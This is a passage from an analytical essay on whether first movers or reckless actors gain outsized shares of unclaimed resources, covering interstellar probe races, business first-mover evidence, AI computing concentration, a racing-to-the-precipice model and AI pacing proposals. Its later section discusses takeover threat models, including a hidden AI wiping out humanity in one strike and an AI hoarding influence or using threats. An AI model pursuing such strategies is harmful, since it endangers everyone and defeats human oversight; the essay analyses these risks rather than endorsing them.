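Sandberg also calculates how much of its resources a group should put into speed. If it puts a fraction *f* into building probes and the rest into launching them, the probes travel at √(1 − *f*²) times the speed of light. If it puts half into building probes, they reach 87% of light speed. If it puts in a tenth, they reach 99.5%, but it has only a fifth as many probes.

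Nearby targets don't need such fast probes. If a group wants to reach everything at the same time, it can send probes more slowly to closer places. Sandberg's formula then implies that it can put about 42% of its resources into probes and still have the most distant ones approach the speed of light. (He gives 27%, which seems to leave out a factor of one half.)

The poorer group could concentrate on sending very fast probes to a few valuable targets. This works only if the richer group doesn't find out in time, because otherwise it can do the same and still win. Sandberg therefore expects secrecy and unpredictable choices of target to matter. Taylor's majority similarly had to know its rival's policy to copy it.

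Dust and radiation also limit how fast a probe can travel without being destroyed. Once both groups can reach that limit, the richer one can only send more probes, which Sandberg compares to buying more lottery tickets. A poorer group might then gamble on speeds at which most of its probes would fail.

The poorer group can also win by collecting resources nearby before aiming further away. In Sandberg's example, the richer group has 80% of a solar system's resources and uses them to reach a place 200 light-years away in 240 years. Its rival can travel at only 55% of light speed and would need 361 years. But if the rival first gathers resources from nearby stars, it can arrive in as little as 214 years. To win, it has to spend between seven and 40 years gathering.

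This strategy works only because the richer group made the mistake of not claiming the nearby stars first. Sandberg also notes that the time needed to put new resources to use could make the strategy fail over short distances. In the 2013 plan, building a swarm takes three or four decades. Adding 40 years to the rival's 214 would make the rival lose the 200-light-year race, but would hardly matter over two million light-years.

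### How far a head start reaches

A slower probe that leaves first wins only if its head start is longer than the time a faster probe saves on the journey. Over a distance *L*, a probe with speed *v*₂ overtakes one with speed *v*₁ if it leaves less than *L*/*v*₁ − *L*/*v*₂ later. The table ignores the expansion of the universe.

| Distance | Head start a 50% light-speed probe needs against an 80% one | Head start a 99% light-speed probe needs against a 99.9% one |
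|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light-years (nearest star) | 3 years | 2 weeks |
| 1,000 light-years | 750 years | 9 years |
| 100,000 light-years (width of the Milky Way) | 75,000 years | 910 years |
| 2.5 million light-years (Andromeda) | 1.9 million years | 23,000 years |
| 1 billion light-years | 750 million years | 9 million years |

A lead of a few years could be enough to win the nearest stars. But for distant galaxies, even a small improvement in speed outweighs any head start we are likely to see during the AI transition. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light-years, it is worth waiting a year to go faster by a billionth of the speed of light.

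He concludes that rational competitors might all wait until their technology is mature. The richer group would then win, so the poorer one has a reason to leave early and secretly. The richer group's advantage also supports Jordan Stone's guess that competition beyond the solar system has almost no chance of deciding the outcome. If the richest group at launch can take everything, competition on Earth and around the Sun will already have determined which group that is.

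### Two costs of delay

The accelerating expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Sandberg puts the limit for anything launched today at about 15 billion light-years. Each year of delay brings that limit about one light-year closer, measured in today's distances. The reachable volume is proportional to the cube of that distance, so it shrinks by about three parts in 15 billion, or one in five billion, every year. A ten-year delay would put about 20 of the 10 billion galaxies that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider reachable out of reach. Christiano's comparison of decades with millions of millennia also implies that the loss is negligible.

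Humanity as a whole might gain from waiting. In the 2013 plan, probes travelling at 80% of light speed can reach more than six times as many galaxies as probes at 50%. If waiting a century made the faster probes possible, the gain would far exceed the roughly 200 galaxies lost to the delay.

An actor with rivals can lose much more by waiting, because a rival may arrive first. A reader commenting on a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave this as one way the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, since a race to launch probes could disadvantage people who want to reflect before launching.

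The disadvantage of launching later depends on what a first arrival can claim. Suppose two groups both send probes at the highest possible speed, one of them ten years after the other. If they aim at the same star, the later group gets nothing. If they land on opposite sides of the same galaxy and spread out at the same speed, each gets about half, because the delay shifts the boundary between them by less than five light-years in a galaxy perhaps 100,000 light-years across.

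A group with more landing sites also gets a larger share of the galaxy. If the early and later groups both scatter their probes at random, and send them in proportion to their resources, their shares should be roughly proportional to their resources too. The early group can get much more than that only if it has a lead of many thousands of years or can stop later probes from landing.

A short head start is most valuable for claiming nearby stars. The early group can take these stars outright and use their resources to launch larger and faster fleets. Its rivals can keep up only if they reach enough other nearby stars before the first of those fleets leaves.

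### Can the first arrival hold what it claims?

Sandberg assumes in his model that nobody can take a claim by force. He reasons that a group able to convert matter into energy could destroy its own resources rather than surrender them. An invader would then lose whatever it had used in the attack. The threat of this would deter an invader who wanted the resources, but not one who wanted to eliminate the group.

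A broader argument rests on defence dominance, which means that holding a place costs much less than taking it. In a 2026 talk for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin presented an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda. Each galaxy belongs to a single civilisation with fully developed technology, and the attacker has three possible weapons:

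- **Lasers** arrive without warning. But the attacker sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It can hit a star or a planet, whose path is predictable, but not a habitat that keeps changing course.
- **Projectiles** near the speed of light can steer towards a moving target. At 90% of light speed, they give the defender more than 250,000 years of warning if it sees the launch. The defender only has to push them slightly off course.
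- **Invasion fleets** have to slow down, which makes them visible for thousands of years. They then face an enemy with all its industry nearby.

Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, so a settlement phase of a few million years could decide who owns what for the rest of time.

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of Millidge's analysis, disputes much of the physics but accepts that the conclusion is probably right. One objection is that laser beams spread out. By the standard formula, visible light from a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide would cover a spot nearly 30 million kilometres wide by the time it reached Andromeda. Focusing the beam on a target a few hundred kilometres wide would take an array about 100 million kilometres across. The critique gives a figure at least a thousand times larger, which doesn't follow from the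 formula it uses. The spreading makes attacks harder, so it strengthens the case for defence.

The critique also objects that deflecting a projectile takes much more than a nudge, and estimates 10²⁰ joules for one weighing a million tons. But accelerating that projectile to 90% of light speed takes about 10²⁶ joules, so the defender would still use only about a millionth as much energy as the attacker.

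The assumption that the two sides are equally matched is a more serious problem in a race, because an early claimant might be much poorer than later rivals or have worse technology. Even if capturing a place takes ten times the resources needed to hold it, an attacker with more than ten times the defender's resources can succeed.

The nearby stars where a head start matters most are also the hardest to hold, because distance protects them much less than it protects galaxies. If two rivals are ten light-years apart, an attacker using a laser has to predict the target's movements over 20 years instead of five million. If the attacker launches a projectile at 90% of light speed, the target has about one year of warning.

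New claims are weaker still. A 30-gram replicator lands without lasers or telescopes and might need decades to build a swarm. A rival who arrived during that time would meet almost no resistance. The safest defence Wiblin describes is to move people and industry away from stars into billions of wandering habitats, but these use energy less efficiently than a Dyson swarm. A group that wants to get the most from its stars therefore has to leave itself more exposed to attack.

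Carlsmith is wary of how confidently people tell him that space warfare favours defence. His talk concerned value systems that would burn resources just to expand faster, and he thinks the danger they pose depends on physics he doesn't claim to know well. One commenter put the chance of defence dominance at about 80% in most respects, but agreed that the dynamics are unclear. The estimate is a personal judgement about technology that nobody has built, and it covers a wide range of cases. The evidence seems to support a higher figure for established galaxies and a lower one for recently settled stars.

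Speed would matter even if defence dominance were much less likely. Suppose an actor with 1% of the world's resources reaches 90% of the stars first. It keeps them all if defence dominates, but otherwise rivals eventually reduce its share of the stars to 1%. Its expected share is about 72% if the chance of defence dominance is 80%, and still about 19% if the chance is 20%.

If attackers have the advantage, shares depend more on later strength, but early claims add to that strength too. If taking stars requires ten times as many resources as holding them, an actor with 1% of all resources can't hold out against everyone else united, but it can if new stars raise its share above about 9%. Rivals who plan to take back its claims would have to do so before then, which may be impossible if news of its expansion takes decades to reach them.

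## Claiming computing capacity and new industries on Earth

Companies have raced for new markets for more than a century and are now racing for computing capacity, so we can check how much they have gained by moving first. We can't do this for the stars, which nobody has raced for yet.

### The case for leading and the case for following

In the early 1980s, business schools and consultants taught that a company should be the first to enter a new market, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip*. In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), the management researchers Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery described three possible sources of this advantage. A pioneer can keep a technological lead through patents, secrecy or practice. It can take scarce inputs, such as a mineral deposit or the best location for a shop, before its rivals do. It can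 also benefit from switching costs, the money and effort customers would need to change suppliers.

A decade later, in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages*, Lieberman and Montgomery (1998) added network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. But they also warned that pioneers often acquire the wrong resources, because nobody yet knows what the market will need.

Followers also have advantages. They can copy the pioneer's work, wait until it is clear what customers want, and enter when a new technology makes the pioneer's product obsolete. The pioneer may respond slowly because it has invested in the old technology. Lieberman and Montgomery's handbook chapter *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012) reports Edwin Mansfield's finding that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of the pioneer's cost, and that they duplicated 60% of such innovations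 within four years. It also cites Agarwal and Gort's study of 46 major products, which found that the average wait before a competitor appeared fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years in 1967–86.

A pioneer can also move before its suppliers are ready. Adner and Kapoor studied companies that make the machines for printing circuits onto chips. Those that moved first to a new generation of machines did badly if other companies had not yet solved problems with the masks and chemicals the machines needed.

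### What became of the pioneers

*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) is the best-known test of whether pioneers do well. Earlier researchers mostly relied on surveys of existing companies, which leave out pioneers that have disappeared. Golder and Tellis instead read books and articles written while each market was developing. They covered about 500 brands in 50 product categories, and could identify the first company to sell the product in 36 of those categories.

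They compared these pioneers with "early leaders", the companies that had the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share in 1990 | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |
| Average entry date | First | 13 years after the pioneer |

Most people have forgotten the pioneers that failed. Chux sold disposable nappies 11 years before Pampers, and MITS sold personal computers six years before IBM. Among products introduced after the Second World War, the pioneer typically led the market for only five years.

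Pioneers in PIMS, a widely used business database, had an average market share of about 30%. Golder and Tellis found a lower average and attribute roughly half of the difference to PIMS leaving out pioneers that failed, since the survivors in their own sample had an average share of 19%. They attribute the rest to mistakes about who came first. In PIMS, 52% of businesses described themselves as pioneers. Another group of researchers had treated Miller Lite as the first light beer, although Trommer's Red Letter preceded it by 14 years.

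The comparison with early leaders is less informative than it looks. A company counts as an early leader only if it has already beaten its competitors, so we would expect few of them to fail later. To know whether following is a better strategy, we would also need to know how many followers entered at the same time and failed.

Lieberman and Montgomery had a different objection, about how markets are defined. Golder and Tellis treat 3M as the pioneer in copying machines and Xerox as a follower. But 3M's machine needed coated paper, and Xerox arguably pioneered a separate market for plain-paper copiers. Golder and Tellis had anticipated this kind of argument. If we define markets narrowly enough, every market leader becomes the pioneer of something, and no evidence could count against the theory that pioneers have an advantage.

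A 10% market share also isn't necessarily small relative to the resources a pioneer started with. About 30 companies made copying machines when Xerox entered the market in 1959. If they had all had similar resources, market shares proportional to those resources would have been about 3% each, roughly a third of the average pioneer's 10%. These figures don't include the pioneers' initial share of the relevant resources, so they can't directly confirm or refute the strategy-stealing assumption. They do show that being first rarely gives a company most of a market for long.

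### What later researchers concluded

Researchers' methods strongly affected what they found. VanderWerf and Mahon examined 90 tests from 22 studies for four questionable choices: measuring success by market share, choosing favourable industries, ignoring differences in companies' abilities, and leaving out failures. According to Lieberman and Montgomery, a test with none of these flaws had an 8% chance of finding that pioneers did better, while a test with all four had a 99% chance. Leaving out failures had no significant effect, although Golder and Tellis had found that it accounted for half of the exaggeration in market shares.

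Some first-mover advantages are real. Even among money market funds, which are easy to copy, the first fund of a given kind had an average market share of 29%, compared with 19% for the second and 6% for the third. Boulding and Christen found that pioneers made higher profits for their first 12 to 14 years, but lower profits after that. In a race to claim unowned resources, the early gain could matter more than the later disadvantage, because a company could spend its early profits on something more permanent than market share.

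A pioneer's size and commitment also matter. Cui and Lui studied 4,480 companies in China and found that pioneers did better in both market share and profit if they were larger or committed more resources. Golder and Tellis thought early leaders succeeded for similar reasons. Tellis told the Los Angeles Times (1996) that success depends on seeing that a market will become large and having the persistence and willingness to invest in it. This favours the strategy-stealing assumption, because a majority can usually commit more resources than a minority even if it starts later.

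The speed of technological change may be the most important condition. Suarez and Lanzolla concluded that pioneers are more likely to keep their advantage when both the market and the technology change slowly. Lanzolla and other colleagues later found that Europe's first mobile phone operators lost their advantage in both market share and profit when 3G replaced 2G. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* (2002) similarly reports that, across 36 product categories, pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later versions of a product were much better than early ones.

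Lieberman now thinks that first movers don't do well on balance, but that being first is better in some circumstances. He wrote in an earlier encyclopedia entry, *First mover advantage* (Lieberman, 2010), that taking scarce inputs before others is appealing in theory but seldom gives a large advantage in practice.

### Who has the world's computing capacity

Computing capacity may be an exception, because AI companies need enormous amounts of it and cannot always get enough. But unlike land, it has to be made. A company claims it by reserving chips, memory, electricity and building sites before its rivals do. A reservation keeps others out only until suppliers can produce more, and a large order may help pay for that expansion.

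Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held the most, largely because it designs its own chips.

The companies that develop the most advanced AI often don't own the computing capacity they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs from cloud providers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much capacity each leading developer uses, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. If we assume that OpenAI's capacity grew steadily during 2025, we can also work out roughly how long before the end of the year it was using as much as each rival used at year-end.

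| Developer | Capacity used, end of 2025 | 90% range | Months behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million | 1 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million | 3 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million | 4–5 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million | 8 |

No developer used close to a majority of the world's computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15%, and that the five developers together probably used less than half.

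OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, doubling every six months. Its capacity at the start of that period was only 6% of its capacity at the end. Early capacity is therefore worth little in itself, and matters mainly if it helps a company get more.

### Buying a place in the queue

Anthropic has made some of the largest reservations of computing capacity. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* puts its future commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power, equipment leases and data centres. They include about $161 billion to the chip designer Broadcom, $121 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI unit. The commitments run until 2045, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

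Only about $70 billion of the $895 billion is due within a year. Anthropic spent about $10 billion on infrastructure and computing in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would take about 22 years to spend $895 billion.

The cloud companies have made larger commitments, totalling more than $3 trillion for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, according to Bloomberg figures reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, as well as some unrelated spending. Adding Anthropic's $895 billion to it could count some spending twice, because Google and Amazon may use part of their commitments to build what Anthropic has agreed to rent.

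Companies that book computing capacity late pay more or wait longer. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, but demand grew faster than it expected and it had to buy $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. If that capacity cost 50% more than usual, booking late cost Anthropic about $1.7 billion, or a tenth of its revenue for the quarter. A new competitor might have to wait over a year for cheaper capacity. By the time that capacity arrived, a rival's would be four to eight times larger if it grew as fast as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025.

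Still, a company with enough money can buy access to computing capacity. SpaceX, which uses the least computing capacity of the five developers, rents some of its data centres to Anthropic and Google. An owner with spare capacity has a reason to sell it, even to a direct competitor. By contrast, the owner of a permanent claim on land or a star has little reason to part with it if it costs nothing to keep.

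Reserving early can also be a mistake. Anthropic's commitments are several times its $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and it must pay even if demand falls. Lieberman and Montgomery's warning that early movers may acquire the wrong resources also applies, because contracts that last until 2045 could outlive several generations of chips.

### Whether an early lead in computing grows by itself

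A company that gets computing capacity early can use it to earn money for more capacity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $17 billion. That was 47% more than in the previous quarter. PYMNTS calculates in *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* that each dollar the company spent on computing brought in $1.70.

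But Anthropic also has to pay for staff and other expenses. It reported an operating loss of $567 million, partly because of the short-term capacity and a $2 billion charge for matching donations. Reports put its adjusted operating margin at 11% or 15%. If it reinvested all of that profit and each additional dollar of costs earned as much revenue as before, it could grow by 12–18% a quarter, doubling in size every 13 to 18 months. OpenAI's computing capacity doubled two to three times as fast.

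Profits alone therefore can't fund growth at recent rates, so most of the money has to come from investors, lenders or a parent company's other businesses. An early success may attract investors, but they can also back a promising follower.

OpenAI's experience suggests that an early lead in AI computing can shrink quickly. OpenAI started the boom in AI computing, and in 2025 it earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic. Nine months later, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $67 billion a year and OpenAI's at near $50 billion. These figures would put Anthropic ahead, though PYMNTS describes the gap only as narrowing. Either way, Anthropic gained on OpenAI quickly, even though it was using about a third less computing capacity at the end of 2025.

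Ownership of computing capacity shows a clearer trend towards concentration. In less than two years, the five largest owners went from having 1.7 times as much as everyone else combined to 2.4 times as much. At that pace, they would hold 90% of the total in about six years. However, they started with large profits from advertising, software and online shopping, and chose to spend them on AI, so their growing share may be due more to how much they were willing to spend than to how early they began.

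A company might also use its AI to research the next generation of AI. If more computing capacity meant faster research, and faster research led to better AI, an early lead could grow without much help from investors. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) describes a securities filing in which Anthropic also reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

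Writing code is only part of AI research, and code volume is a poor measure of progress. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The evidence is mixed, and the effect may be too new to measure.

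The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading models by only some months, and most of them come from Chinese companies that have far less computing capacity than the leading developers. This suggests that early leads do not yet grow strongly by themselves.

This is only partly reassuring, because a constant lag in time becomes a larger gap in capability if progress accelerates, as we saw with countries' output. Open-weight models also spread the quality of AI more evenly than the quantity of work it can do. Two companies may run the same model, but one with 20 times as many chips can run about 20 times as many copies. If AI does most of the world's work, shares of computing capacity could matter more than who has the best model.

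### Shutting competitors out

Governments can stop a competitor from buying at any price, which reservations alone cannot do. Epoch AI estimates, from data that does not cover every owner, that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. China produces about a fifth of world output by the figures in Davidson's essay, so its companies own about a quarter of what they would if capacity were proportional to output. American export controls are probably part of the reason.

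Chinese companies have partly avoided the controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. The United States moved to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

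The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these data centres.

A company that starts six months behind the leaders and progresses half as fast as they do will be 18 months behind after two years. But releasing models half as often wouldn't necessarily halve a company's rate of progress, since each release could be a larger improvement. The report also concerns one company's expectations, and the rule has been in force for only a few weeks.

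Export controls are an indirect advantage of moving first. The United States can impose them because it and its allies control important parts of the chip supply chain, partly because they have led in chips for a long time. An early lead can therefore give a country the means to prevent others from copying it. But the controls also give Chinese companies a strong reason to buy chips from domestic makers such as Huawei, so their effect could shrink once those makers can produce enough good chips. If most of the AI transition happens before then, the controls may delay competitors for as long as the leader needs.

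The leaders also try to stop competitors from training on their models' output, a practice known as distillation. Asianet Newsable notes that distillation can bring Anthropic revenue, because the copiers pay to use its models, although Anthropic has been trying to limit it. A country trying to outgrow the world faces the same conflict between sales and secrecy, and in both cases it helps followers.

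### When AI does the copying

Most of this evidence comes from markets where people did both the pioneering and the copying. Imitation took a few years, during which the economy grew little. Mansfield's four years are about an eighth of the 30 years that national economies have recently taken to double. If the economy doubled every year, copying would have to take about seven weeks to be as fast relative to growth. AI might well copy software that quickly. Building a new chip factory or power station in seven weeks would be much harder, even with perfect plans.

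Followers would also need something to copy. A pioneer in an ordinary market has to sell its product, so competitors can buy it and take it apart. A company with advanced AI could instead use it internally to design machines or do research. OpenAI already used about half of its computing capacity for research and training in 2025. Selling less of its AI would reduce a company's revenue but also reveal less to competitors whose own AI had become very good at copying.

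AI agents may weaken the advantage of being familiar to customers. In Trondheim, Norway, the first discount grocery chain kept an advantage even though its competitors' stores were essentially the same. An AI agent that did someone's shopping would have less reason to prefer the first chain. It could also do much of the work of changing suppliers, such as moving data and rewriting software. But people may be reluctant to switch from an agent that has learned their habits.

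The effect of AI on slow and complacent incumbents is harder to predict. A company run largely by AI could reorganise faster than one that has to retrain its staff, but its owners might still hesitate to replace a profitable product. Many pioneers failed because they didn't respond in time, so if AI removed this weakness, followers would lose one of their main opportunities.

Rapid technological change should at first shorten leads, as it did for mobile operators. But a leader can sometimes keep its position across generations of a technology. Samsung was repeatedly first to sell new generations of memory chips, and it used the high early profits from each generation to develop the next. A developer that used its AI to build better AI could also keep its lead. But if rivals kept overtaking the leader, the company ahead when the technology stopped improving might benefit more than the pioneer,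 because slower change would make its position easier to keep.

Lieberman's conclusion that taking scarce inputs seldom gives a large advantage should still apply where suppliers can make more or buyers can find substitutes. This includes chips over several years, but perhaps not over the few months in which a leader might double its capacity several times. The conclusion applies least to inputs that nobody can make more of. If AI and robots made chips and power stations cheap, the scarce input would be land to put them on, and an early owner of suitable land could keep its advantage long after its first chips were worthless.

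## Whether reckless actors end up with more

A company can buy the same chips as its rival, hire away its engineers and copy its products. It may be less willing to copy the rival's attitude to risk or rules. Four traits of this kind could help an actor claim more than its share:

- It may accept a risk of catastrophe, and so save the time that others spend on safety.
- It may skip reflection, claiming things while others are still deciding what they want them for.
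- It may have no scruples about lying, stealing or making threats.
- It may waste resources for speed, burning much of what it claims to reach the next place sooner.

A majority could imitate any of these, but only by giving up some of what it wanted the resources for. The strategy-stealing assumption is much less useful if humans could match the AI only by carrying out a plan they would hate.

### Christiano on recklessness, single-mindedness and threats

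Christiano includes recklessness among the eleven ways his assumption could fail. Someone who doesn't care whether the world is destroyed can use productive but dangerous strategies that cautious people won't copy. He still thinks this is probably not a big deal, because extinction seems much easier to cause on purpose than through carelessness. Fewer people want to kill everyone than are careless about it, but he doesn't think the difference is large enough to make accidents the larger danger. He adds that this depends on technology and that he could easily be wrong.

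His argument compares two causes of extinction. It does not establish how much a reckless actor gains if no accident happens, which is what matters for the actor's share of the unclaimed resources.

Christiano also considers an AI that spends everything it has on influencing the long-run future. If it starts with 1% of resources and humans spend only a tenth of theirs this way, the AI gets 1 / (1 + 9.9), or about 9%, of the influence. He thinks this advantage is limited because the AI can gain it only once, and because a majority could take some of it back, for example by taxing savers. He also expects most of what people want in the short term to be compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, though he isn't confident of this.

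A race for unclaimed resources weakens the first of these reasons, because the pool is divided only once. The tax is more promising. Humans who still held 91% of everything could probably collect it on Earth, but they would have trouble collecting it from someone who had left for another star.

Threats could shift shares much further. Christiano imagines a world in which 99% of agents want one thing and 1% want another, and the 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The majority can't credibly make the same threat because it cares too much about the world. If the threat works, the minority's share rises 50-fold, which would otherwise take a head start of more than six doublings. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this problem is, but he can imagine it being a big deal.

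A commenter on his post objected that an unscrupulous minority might not bother to bargain. A hidden AI could try to wipe out humanity in a single strike, and humanity can't respond in kind to an enemy it doesn't know about. The commenter guessed that a group with just 0.25% of the world's resources would have a good chance of winning, since current technology favours attackers. The objection doesn't depend on that figure, because people can't copy a strategy if it kills them first.

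Free societies have done well in competition with dictatorships, so one might hope that the benefits of scruples make up for their disadvantages. Carlsmith points out that this record covers only about a century, and calls it a small sample for judging every possible political system.

### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects the risks that teams take in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

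Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. How much a team values a rival's success depends on the enmity between them, *e*. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *µ* / (*e* × *n*), where *n* is the number of teams, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. They derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster when *µ* is 2, which means that teams' capabilities can differ by up to twice the most a team can gain by dropping its precautions.

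| | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win. A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, which happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five. But when capabilities are unknown, a small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount with two teams as with five.

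More surprisingly, information increases the risk. Suppose two bitter rivals know that their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. If the leader takes full precautions, it scores 0.5, and the other team can beat that by lowering its safety level to just under 0.7. They keep lowering their safety levels in turn until the leader's reaches 0.3. They stop there because the rival would need a safety level of zero to match the leader, which would guarantee disaster. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If neither team had known any capabilities, including its own, both would have chosen complete safety.

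Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *µ* at 10 and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. In most other cases, Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams merge. They also recommend building trust between teams and steering research towards approaches where skipping safety precautions brings little gain.

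The model is very simple. It covers one race with one winner and assumes that every team understands the danger equally well. Its results show how racing could lead people who would rather be careful to act recklessly, but the percentages aren't forecasts.

### Does recklessness defeat itself?

When capabilities are unknown, all the teams in this model choose the same safety level, so each has the same chance of winning. Racing makes disaster more likely without favouring any team. We can test whether a reckless team gets more by fixing one team at complete safety and letting the other choose. The table uses two teams that don't know their capabilities, with *µ* equal to 1 so that cutting corners matters more.

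| Reckless team's safety | Reckless team succeeds | Careful team succeeds | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A little recklessness slightly raises the reckless team's chance of success, while a lot lowers it. The reply that reckless actors destroy themselves is therefore partly right, but they also destroy everyone else, and the careful team does worse at every step. If the reckless team chooses 0.5 and the world survives, there is a 78% chance that the reckless team won.

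Other gambles ruin only the gambler. A company can go bankrupt from borrowing too much, or lose a probe that had no shielding, without harming anyone else. In a group of 100 actors with one unit of resources each, ten might take a gamble that ruins 80% of those who try it and makes the others grow tenfold. On average, two gamblers survive with 20 units between them, while the cautious actors still have 90. The gamblers' combined share rises from 10% to 18%, even though most of them are ruined. If the survivors had only tripled their resources, the group's share would have fallen to about 6%.

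A reckless group gains, on average, when its members' chance of survival times the survivors' growth factor exceeds 1. This matters most when there are many reckless actors. A single one will probably fail, but among thousands, a few are likely to succeed and claim a great deal.

### What a 90-day wait costs

Caution also takes time. Suppose two actors have equal capacity, and one stops growing for 90 days to check that its machines are safe. If capacity doubles every year, the other actor grows by about 19% during the wait, and the careful actor's share of their combined capacity falls from 50% to about 46%. If capacity doubles every month, the other actor grows almost eightfold, and the careful actor's share falls to about 11%.

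| Length of wait | Doubling every year | Doubling every six months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 49% | 49% | 42% |
| 6 weeks | 48% | 46% | 28% |
| 60 days | 47% | 44% | 20% |
| 90 days | 46% | 42% | 11% |

Faster growth makes voluntary caution much harder to sustain, because an actor that waits alone might reasonably accept the losses in the first column, but few would accept those in the last. If both actors wait 90 days, however, each keeps its 50%, and the delay is far too short to put a noticeable number of galaxies out of reach.

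In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed that all frontier AI companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a model with significantly greater capabilities before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. The aim is to keep humans involved in developing AI and give them time to test each model before it helps build the next.

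Anthropic has started doing some of this alone. It is trying a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety research, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In the table, a company that stood still for six weeks would lose only a few percentage points at the growth rates we have seen in AI computing, which doubled every six months at OpenAI.

In practice, waiting would set the company back less than the table implies, because it could still sell the new model and use older ones for research. But it would have to wait again after every major model. Suppose two companies start with equal capacity, and each new model doubles a company's capacity and takes 180 days to develop, or 270 with the wait. After about three years, the company that never waits has doubled its capacity six times. The one that always waits has doubled its capacity four times and has 20% of their combined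 capacity.

A law would prevent this among the companies it covers, but not between them and companies abroad. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept working at full speed, two to four 90-day waits could erase that lead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. It also quotes Greg Casar, a member of Congress who considers a slowdown inadequate and wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

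In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that America has more room to slow down than Dario Amodei thinks it has. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party took part. The answer would separate two easily confused objections. An agreement that binds everyone solves the problem if Amodei fears only that others would get ahead, but not if he also thinks the benefits of AI are too great to postpone.

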